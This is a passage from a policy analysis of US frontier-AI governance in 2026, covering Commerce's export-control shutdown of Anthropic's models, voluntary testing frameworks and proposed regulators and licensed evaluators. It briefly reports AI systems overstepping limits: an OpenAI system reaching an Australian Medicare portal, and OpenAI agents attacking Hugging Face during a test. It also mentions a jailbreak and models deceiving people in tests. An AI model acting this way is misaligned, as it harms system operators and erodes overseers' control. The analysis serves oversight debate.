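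At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, it required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

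Commentators correctly guessed at once that this was an "is informed" letter. Bloomberg published the text on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* and Mayer Brown's legal analysis *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) both identify it as one. When a House committee asked about the letter in July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler defended it by explaining how the bureau issues "is-informed" letters, according to S&P Global (2026).

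The letter relied on a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and on a regulation covering exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that such services would use or obtain the models, but he gave no supporting facts. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reported that the company had received only verbal evidence, which concerned one narrow jailbreak.

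Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On June 26, a second letter allowed a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Meanwhile, the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after the first letter.

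OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without needing a letter. On June 26 it released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported the request alongside the end of the Anthropic controls. OpenAI called the limited release a "short-term step" while the government worked out a repeatable process.

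### Objections to the suspension

Anthropic mainly objected that the jailbreak had revealed nothing new. It tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position, though they may not have known everything the government knew.

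On the public evidence, the case for an emergency was weak. Kessler told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Pressed on who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had apparently prompted the order. They may have reached this view only after June 12, which would mean that Commerce acted before evaluating the risks.

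The main legal objection is that using a model isn't an export. Export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but only if the company releases the technology itself, for instance by showing the person source code. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. According to the Mayer Brown analysis in Mondaq, BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill now before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that BIS doesn't already have it.

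The government's best reply is probably based on distillation, in which someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. If people can reproduce a model with enough access to it, giving them access starts to resemble transferring the model. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing this to how the same regulations treat software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from the finished program that a computer runs, but the regulations still don't treat giving someone the finished program as a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's reading seems better, though no court has ruled on it.

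The order was also much broader than its stated reason. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, while the letter covered every foreign person. Mayer Brown's lawyers accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but they found no precedent for turning that worry into a worldwide licence requirement. Sanctions law was another option, since the Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but Harvard Law Review considers it an even weaker basis. Congress has barred the president from using that law to control "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

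Finally, some people suspected that a grudge against Anthropic had motivated the order. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by designating it a supply-chain risk. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), by a former State Department legal adviser, noted that it wasn't clear why the government had singled out Anthropic. It suggested that Commerce could end the speculation by explaining the threat and whether other models posed it too. No public evidence proves that the dispute influenced the order, but Commerce had no published criteria it could use to show that it had treated Anthropic like any other company.

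### Criteria, reasons and a route of appeal

The case shows that a government without a regulator can act quickly. Fable 5 went from release to shutdown in three days, and the company fixed the reported weakness in less than three weeks. If the danger had been as serious as officials feared, acting this quickly would have been better than holding a slow hearing.

Acting this quickly left basic questions about the order unanswered. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked which tests Commerce had relied on, whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first, what would persuade Commerce to lift the order, and who would decide. A licensing statute would normally settle most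 of these questions before the first case arose. The members also asked whether Commerce had followed the 2018 Act's own requirement for interagency review and public notice before it identifies an emerging technology to control.

Kessler confirmed in July that there had been no interagency review and said none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but an "is informed" letter doesn't need their approval. Commerce could therefore cut off every foreign user of a model with fewer checks than a single request to restore access would go through.

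Anthropic had no practical way to appeal. Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence, but that procedure suits a manufacturer with a few known buyers, and Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users. The company negotiated instead. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued in Washington on June 23 to have the order thrown out. A week later Commerce lifted the controls, and Legion dropped the case, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records. No court ruled on the government's reading of the law, and the government can use it again.

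Lutnick's letter of June 30 makes that a real possibility. According to the letter, Anthropic has promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserves the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane, which represented Legion and so isn't neutral, correctly points out that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the requirement and includes no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

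After the FDA approved aducanumab, Congress could at least hold the agency to its own procedures. In the Anthropic case, investigators would have trouble finding a procedure that Commerce broke, apart from the disputed one in the 2018 Act.

### The executive order of June 2

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order that promised a gentler approach. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its new model was a "covered frontier model", meaning one with advanced enough hacking abilities. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the two would choose together. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models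 were covered, using classified tests.

An earlier draft set the review period at 90 days. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could run the government's review alongside their other preparations and release on schedule. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes him as adding that the framework was meant only for large jumps in hacking ability, not for every new model version.

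The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. That disclaimer applies only to that section, and the order separately preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, including export controls. The licence requirement that Commerce imposed on Anthropic ten days later therefore didn't legally contradict the order, though critics thought it did. The order contains no promise to companies that the government won't block a model, and it states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

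The executive order doesn't say how the government should choose trusted partners, although early access to a powerful model is valuable to a security company or a bank. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that this could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

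The agencies finished the framework by their August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The tests should stay classified because developers could train their models to pass them and attackers could learn what to look for, but this is not a reason to withhold which companies take part or when the process applies.

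### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding".

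On October 4 he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force (SI Force). Congress has given the Force no powers of its own. Its most concrete step so far has been to set a December 31 deadline for hiring auditors, which the accord had promised only in general terms, without a date.

| Arrangement | What companies are asked to do or have promised | Who checks | What has happened since |
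|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2 | Give the government up to 30 days' access to the most capable hacking models before other partners get them | The NSA decides which models are covered, and government evaluators test them | Agencies finished the framework by August 1 but had not published it by September 10 |
| Anthropic's commitments, June 30 | Give early access to models and safeguards, report serious jailbreaks, supply staff and computing for joint research, help write an industry standard | Commerce, which can reimpose export controls | Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1 |
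| White House Accord, September 29 | Maintain internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Auditors whom the companies hire, with the SI Force overseeing | The SI Force set a deadline of December 31 for hiring auditors |

Of the three, only Anthropic's commitments carry an obvious penalty if broken. The accord leaves the most important checking to auditors the companies choose and presumably pay. Financial auditors work on the same terms, but they must meet professional standards and can lose their licences. AI auditors have neither standards nor licences yet, so an audit could be thorough or nearly worthless, and outsiders may not be able to tell which.

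The FTC could make some of these promises matter more. If a company falsely told its customers that an independent auditor had approved its safety controls, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. This gives the government some power over public claims, but it does nothing about a company that quietly decides not to hire an auditor, and it may even encourage companies to say less.

### The Medicare portal

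Voluntary arrangements also depend on companies to report their own failures. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI system gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the access.

No frontier AI rule set a deadline for OpenAI to report the incident. If the law had required developers to notify the affected government within 72 hours of discovering such an incident, Australia would have known by September 3 at the latest, and by early August if OpenAI discovered it at the start of that month. Officials could have used the extra time to check what the system had reached and warn the operators of similar portals.

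A reporting duty would not have shortened the time before OpenAI knew. At least 44 of the 84 days had passed by then, so poor detection caused more than half of the delay. To speed up detection, a law would have to require developers to monitor what their systems do and keep usable records, or to let someone else monitor the systems. Governments also need to monitor their own portals.

The case also shows a limit of agreements between American companies and the American government. Anthropic has promised to tell "appropriate government counterparts" about serious misuse, but the promise appears in a section about working with Washington and does not entitle Australia to be notified.

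### The case for voluntary arrangements

Supporters say voluntary arrangements are fast, flexible, and a way for the government to learn before it writes permanent rules, and each claim is partly right.

Voluntary agreements can be set up faster than laws can be passed. Agencies designed the testing framework in 60 days, while Congress has been discussing an AI regulator since 2023. It would be silly to do no testing in the meantime just because a law would be better. But the fastest action of 2026 was compulsory, when Commerce took Fable 5 offline within hours by threatening penalties. Speed is therefore at least as good a reason for a standing emergency power as for voluntary agreements.

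Flexibility matters because any fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated. The NSA can change its tests whenever models improve, without waiting for a vote in Congress or a year of public comment. This flexibility leaves developers uncertain, because they can't see the threshold and have to ask whether their models are covered. A common solution to the same problem is to put the duty in a statute and the technical details in guidance that regulators can update, which keeps most of the flexibility and lets companies know whether they are covered.

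The argument from learning is the strongest of the three. Government evaluators get practice on the newest models, and Anthropic has offered its own engineers and computing power to help them. Congress would probably write a better law after a year or two of this, but only if the people writing it find out what the evaluators learned. Because the framework is secret and the terms of Anthropic's commitments are only partly public, most of the lessons stay inside a few agencies and companies.

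Voluntary testing also needs companies to believe that cooperation will help them, and the June case damaged that belief. Anthropic says it worked with the US government, UK AISI and private testers for weeks before the launch, and that they spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. Commerce still shut the model down three days after release. Anthropic responded by asking for a law that would let the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts, with the same rules for every frontier developer. A large company may find such rules easier to live with than a small competitor would, but Anthropic's complaint about the June shutdown doesn't depend on that advantage.

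At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model whose developer skipped the order's process. The voluntary framework therefore relies on the threat of another export-control letter, and no court has yet ruled on whether such a letter is legal.

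## Choosing which body should be in charge

By the autumn of 2026, the Commerce Department, the NSA, the FTC and the SI Force all had some role in frontier AI, but none had a legal duty to decide whether a model was safe enough to release. A law that creates this duty has to assign it to a particular body.

Congress could create a new agency, put a new office inside an existing department, give more power to the agencies that already regulate medicine, finance and other sectors, or license private evaluators to check models. It could also combine these options. The choice affects how much the body knows, how soon it can start, and whether it can resist pressure from the companies and the White House. It also determines whether anyone is responsible for a general-purpose model before it has a particular use, and how often two agencies do the same work.

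### The 2023 debate

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman asked for a licensing agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM, another witness, preferred to rely on existing regulators because they could act at once in their own fields.

Google and OpenAI also gave the government conflicting advice. In comments to the Commerce Department that June, Google proposed a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement, in which a central body such as NIST would supply technical knowledge and sector regulators would apply it. Google opposed a "Department of AI". OpenAI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, advocated licensing for powerful frontier models. The two proposals partly address different problems, so a government could reasonably adopt both. Google's suits a tool that reads X-rays, because the FDA already knows what a safe diagnosis looks like. OpenAI's suits a model that could do many jobs, some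 of them dangerous, before anyone has decided what to use it for.

Dario Amodei testified in July 2023 that he had no preference between a new agency and an existing one. That position became harder to take after an existing department used an old law to shut down two of his company's models.

That September, Axios published a survey of 213 computer science professors at American universities, and 37 percent chose a new federal department as the best body to regulate AI. Supporters of a new agency sometimes cite this result, but most of the professors did not choose a new department. Computer scientists also have no special knowledge of how agencies work, so the survey is weak evidence about which design would succeed.

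### A new agency

A new agency would regulate only frontier AI. It could hire staff for that work, cover models regardless of their eventual use, and be independent of any department responsible for promoting an industry.

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has made one of the most detailed proposals. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her framework, which borrows from the oversight of national banks and has not yet been introduced as a bill. A National AI Charter Authority, funded by charter fees, would manage federal testing and oversee compliance. It would grant charters to companies worth less than $1 billion, while larger companies would need approval from Congress. Every charter would need renewal after ten years.

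This lets Congress decide about the companies that matter most, although Congress has far fewer technical staff than the new authority would. Funding the authority from fees would protect it from budget cuts but would also create the dependence that the AI Now Institute criticised at the FDA. The framework doesn't define "AI company", so nobody can say how many charters there would be.

The usual objection to a new agency is that it takes too long to set up. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau took over its main powers a year later, with many employees from existing agencies. That was quick by federal standards, but frontier developers release several models in a year. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would address this delay by pausing advanced development until an agency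 exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

The usual argument for a new AI agency is independence, but that argument has weakened. Congress traditionally protected a regulator by letting the president dismiss its leaders only for misconduct or neglect. In *Seila Law* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not protect the consumer bureau's single director in this way. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners despite a statute meant to protect them. A new AI agency would still have its own staff, budget and public record, which would make interference more visible. But calling the agency "independent" in a statute might not keep a president from replacing its head.

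### A new office in an existing department

A new office inside an existing department can use the department's lawyers, payroll and buildings from the start. In 2024, a bipartisan group of U.S. senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, which would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department.

The main current version is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would write rules for developers, receive their incident reports and license private evaluators. The first rules would be due 180 days after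 enactment.

How quickly the office can work depends on whether it inherits people who know the subject. A draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June put CAISI in charge. The draft authorised $100 million a year for the centre, whose appropriation was then $15 million, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). LawAI, a legal research institute, noted that the draft would also have moved CAISI out of NIST and given it a "quasi-regulatory role". The FRONTIER Act dropped all of this, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill never mentions CAISI. The new under secretary would therefore have no guaranteed access to the government's most experienced testers, even though they work in the same department.

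The under secretary would also depend heavily on the secretary of commerce. According to the same critique, the secretary would appoint this official without Senate confirmation, whereas the president appoints and the Senate confirms every other under secretary of commerce. The critique suggests this may be a drafting mistake, since the June draft gave the job to a CAISI director, but Congress could still pass the bill without fixing it. Only the secretary could issue emergency orders, which stop or restrict a model at once because of an imminent danger. The secretary must consult the under secretary first but may ignore the advice.

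Commerce is an awkward home for such powers because it also promotes American business. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. According to The New York Times, Nvidia's lawyers then contacted the agents, and the case moved to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, which may be true, since Justice prosecutes smugglers. House Democrats are also investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions as Commerce secretary. Nobody has proved that they did, but such questions will make it hard for the department to persuade people that it treats all companies alike.

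Congress could choose another department. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal chose the Department of Energy for their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The department runs the national laboratories, which have supercomputers and expertise in nuclear weapons. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, chose the Department of Homeland Security for their AI Kill Switch Act. Homeland Security includes the agency that helps defend power grids and water systems from hackers.

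Each department would probably look hardest for the dangers it already understands. The Department of Energy might be excellent at judging whether a model helps someone build a bomb, but slow to notice a model that deceives its developer. The choice of department also tends to decide which congressional committee handles the bill, so committee chairs may favour a department for reasons that have little to do with AI.

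### Sector regulators and the White House framework

In March 2026, the White House's *National Policy Framework* recommended that Congress "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". Existing regulators would instead oversee AI in their own sectors, and industry would lead the writing of standards.

The framework gives only brief reasons for this recommendation. It lists it among measures to remove barriers to innovation and speed up the use of AI, and it credits existing regulators with "subject matter expertise". It also warns against a patchwork of state rules, but that argument is about which level of government should regulate, not whether the federal government needs a new body to do it.

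The White House is probably right that sector regulators should oversee most uses of AI, though there is a better case for this than the one the framework makes. An AI agency that approved medical software would have to learn medicine, and the FDA would still review the product, so a hospital supplier might need two approvals from officials who disagreed. Bank examiners already know how a bad lending model hurts people. Sector regulators also need no set-up time, they have enforcement powers, and courts know how to review their decisions.

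There is still a gap for models without a particular use, such as those OpenAI was testing when its agents attacked Hugging Face. The White House also argues in the framework that states should not regulate AI development, because it crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. Together, the two recommendations would keep states from regulating AI development without making any federal regulator responsible for it.

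The White House partly anticipated this. In the framework, it asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand frontier models and plan for their risks, in consultation with developers. That would help officials recognise a dangerous model, but it wouldn't give them a lawful way to stop one. When the administration wanted to stop a model three months later, it turned to export controls.

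Google's hub-and-spoke plan would fix part of the expertise problem, since sector regulators could all call on one technical centre. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed something similar for frontier models in his SAFE AI Act (a separate House proposal has the same name), with NIST leading a process to test and verify them. But giving NIST the technical lead wouldn't settle who could order a company to act on a bad test result.

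### Private evaluators under government licence

The fourth option separates the job of evaluating developers from the power to give them orders. The government licenses private organisations with technical staff, each large developer has to hire one, and the evaluator reports to the government. Supporters call these bodies independent verification organisations, or IVOs. One designer of this approach, writing in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, compares it to an "independent crash test" and complains that disclosure-only laws leave developers to evaluate themselves.

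The FRONTIER Act would put this model into federal law, with tiers based on developers' size over the previous three years. A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI, must hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it follows its own published safety framework. A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI, also needs a licensed evaluator to judge whether its safety measures are good enough. Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* stresses this difference. A company with a weak framework could pass the audit by following it, but it should fail the evaluation.

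The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires an organisation seeking an evaluator's licence to submit a plan that explains its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep up with new technology. The under secretary must find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Once hired, the evaluator gets access to unredacted records, personnel and systems. It reports at least every six months to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate the findings before the government sees them. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will fix, and the evaluator then has seven days to say whether the fixes are enough. If the evaluator finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours.

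The developer chooses the evaluator and, in practice, pays it. For the annual audit, the bill forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars any payment that depends on the result. For licensed evaluators, it leaves such protections to conflict-of-interest rules that the under secretary must write. It seems more important to put the protections for licensed evaluators in the bill itself, because their judgement is more consequential.

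The under secretary can revoke an evaluator's licence if it loses its independence, departs from its plan or uses methods that technology has made obsolete. The evaluator can also lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to be unacceptably risky, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act. This exception is sensible because it gives evaluators a reason to put bad news in writing. But the bill's section on evaluators doesn't stop a developer from replacing one it dislikes with another licence-holder, so an evaluator has to worry about losing the developer that pays it as well as losing its licence.

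The bill makes licensed evaluators immune from lawsuits over an AI catastrophe unless the victim proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that the evaluator's wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. Few firms would take the work without some protection, since a single claim could bankrupt them. But the bill protects evaluators so much that losing their licence is almost the only penalty they risk for careless work.

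The bill also requires evaluators to make more than a technical judgement, because it defines acceptable risk mitigation as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No test can determine how much medical progress justifies a given chance of mass death. The under secretary could and should narrow the question by rule, because otherwise a private firm would make a value judgement that belongs to elected officials. In the version that the Washington Examiner article describes, CAISI would set the acceptable level of risk with other government bodies and outside experts.

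The most serious practical problem is that these evaluators hardly exist yet. Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to hire one begins a year after the under secretary first licenses an evaluator able to take on a client, so it would never begin if nobody qualified for a licence. If Congress enacted the bill on March 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due on August 28. A first licence six months later would give developers until about the end of February 2029 to hire an evaluator, and the first regular report might not arrive until that August.

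Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* concludes that government should do the verification at first and hand it over gradually if a healthy private market develops. It would still have government approve the evaluators and keep its own authority to act. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. Licensing private inspectors makes most sense when there are thousands of things to inspect, but with so few developers, one competent public team could know them all well.

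Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency review models before release. Testers may need classified knowledge to recognise a dangerous answer about weapons, but clearances matter much less for judging whether a company's internal monitoring works. Amodei's outline for legislation, published on November 30, divides the work similarly. He wants independent evaluators inside the companies but would give government the authority to block an unsafe model, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

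California has moved ahead of Congress on private checking of AI. In September 2026 it enacted SB 813 and AB 1405, a year after its legislature removed audits from SB 53. The original 2025 version of SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let the state attorney general approve private bodies for renewable three-year terms and withdraw that approval. Developers could have sought certification from one of these bodies, which would have given them a defence against some lawsuits over injury and damage. The 2025 version of AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have taken reports of misconduct. The legislature amended both bills before passing them, so the 2025 versions show the thinking behind the law rather than its current terms.

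The early version of California's SB 813 offered developers legal protection as a reward for volunteering to be evaluated. That would have attracted companies, but victims might have had nobody to sue if a certificate was mistaken. The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, makes evaluation compulsory, so developers need no incentive to take part, and the legal protection goes to the evaluator instead.

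### What the federal proposals would set up

Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act and released a summary of the new version on November 19. It includes an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, which would give the under secretary's work a clearer institutional home. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes.

On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the House's SAFE AI Act. The announcement from Jacobs' office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promises "strong government oversight" but does not name the agency that would provide it.

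In the table, the details of the FRONTIER Act's orders and penalties come from the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), and the details of the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, come from Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

| Proposal | Body in charge | What it must do | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | A new under secretary of commerce; the secretary for emergencies | Write rules within 180 days, license evaluators, review developers' incident reports | Extra assessments of very large developers. The secretary can suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, for 45 days provisionally and 90 days, renewable, in a final order |
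| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | An Office of AI Security in Commerce | Handle broader incident reports, plus disclosure and audits where AI helps build new models | No bill text as of November 26 |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Not named in the sponsors' announcement | Oversee safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks | A stop to models that pose a serious and immediate danger |
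| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Homeland Security | Write rules within 90 days that make companies keep the ability to shut systems down | A slowdown or shutdown after a covered incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defiance |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | A new programme in the Energy Department | Test models above a computing threshold before they reach the market | Compulsory participation in the tests |

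The Hugging Face attack is a useful test of these designs. Under the FRONTIER Act, loss of control of a frontier model is a critical safety incident even when the model is only in internal use. OpenAI would probably have had to tell Commerce within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. The AI Kill Switch Act allows 15 days and might not have required a report at all, because it covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that the attack began inside such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The gap is strange because Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. The Energy Department's tests could also have come too late, since they concern models on their way to market.

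The bills would conflict if Congress passed more than one of them. A developer could owe reports on the same incident to two departments, with different deadlines and definitions. The conflict over shutdowns is worse. According to Trahan's summary, the FRONTIER Act's emergency power would be the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security an overlapping power. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) notes that the department would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. But a duty to consult doesn't settle whose order prevails, and a developer shouldn't have to ask a court to decide that during an emergency.

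Among these designs, an office in Commerce that takes over CAISI's testers looks like the fastest way to get a competent regulator for general-purpose models. Congress could make the office less dependent on the commerce secretary by requiring the Senate to confirm its head and requiring the head's advice to be published whenever the secretary rejects it. Sector regulators would keep regulating particular uses of AI. Licensed evaluators could take on routine checks of the companies' internal practices once there are enough of them that the government can refuse to license bad ones.

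### How each choice can go wrong

Congress could create a new agency and treat the problem as solved, even if the agency had only an acting director and the real decisions were still made elsewhere. Early signs would be missed deadlines for the first rules and a testing staff mostly on loan from other organizations. Companies quickly learn who can help them, so the clearest sign would be a developer still taking its disputes to the White House.

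A department that houses the AI office may put its other business first. Outsiders can look for signs of this in the timing of decisions. If restrictions on a model appear or disappear around a trade negotiation, or if officials prepare the technical assessment after the order it is supposed to justify, the office is justifying decisions that others made. Another warning sign would be a series of emergency orders that the secretary issued against the under secretary's advice, though the public would know this only if the law required that advice to be published.

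Sector regulators can each do their own job properly and still leave a model unexamined. Several agencies may ask a developer for the same documents without any of them testing the model. After an incident, the agencies would spend the first days working out which of them was responsible.

Private evaluators may become too close to the companies that pay them. An evaluator has only about five possible clients, so losing one would mean losing about a fifth of its market. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on how many evaluators there are and how independent they seem. The office should also report how often evaluators find a serious deficiency, how much of each evaluator's income comes from a single developer, and how many of its staff leave to work for one. A developer that changes evaluators shortly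 after a critical report should have to explain the change to the under secretary before the new evaluator starts work.

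## Writing the regulator's powers into law

Whichever body Congress puts in charge will have only the powers its statute grants. The statute's wording matters most when experts disagree. Officials will probably find a way to stop a model that every government expert thinks is dangerous, but if only half of them think so, the law needs to specify how sure officials must be to stop it and what happens to the model while they decide.

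### Which developers the law covers

Most proposals start with the amount of computing used in training, since a developer can report it before anyone has tested the model. Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. The head of the new department would adjust this threshold every year, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill for tests at the Energy Department sets its initial threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Changing it would take much longer, because the energy secretary would have to write a rule and Congress would have to approve it, according to Congress Docket, a site that summarises legislation. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The Sanders bill would therefore cover a new model trained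 with that much computing, even though such a model would no longer be considered advanced.

Thresholds based on computing power become less accurate over time. Developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing, so dangerous models can fall below the threshold. Computing also gets cheaper, so more harmless models exceed it. Somebody has to be able to change the threshold fairly often, and a vote of Congress for each change is probably too slow.

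Some proposals add a financial test. Anthropic's June 2026 framework applies to models above 10^25 operations, but only if the developer either earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development, according to Quartz (2026). This leaves out universities and most start-ups. A laboratory that spends $2 billion a year on research and sells nothing would meet Anthropic's test, but it would escape the FRONTIER Act's duties for large developers, which apply only to those with both high spending and revenue above $50 million.

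### What evidence lets the regulator act

The statute also needs a trigger, the finding that allows officials to restrict a model. The trigger can be a capability of the model or a harm that officials expect.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit AI systems based on their capabilities. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. Testers can check for these abilities without predicting how people will use a model. But evaluators have already seen models deceive people in tests, so a strict reading of "deceive humans" could outlaw products now on sale.

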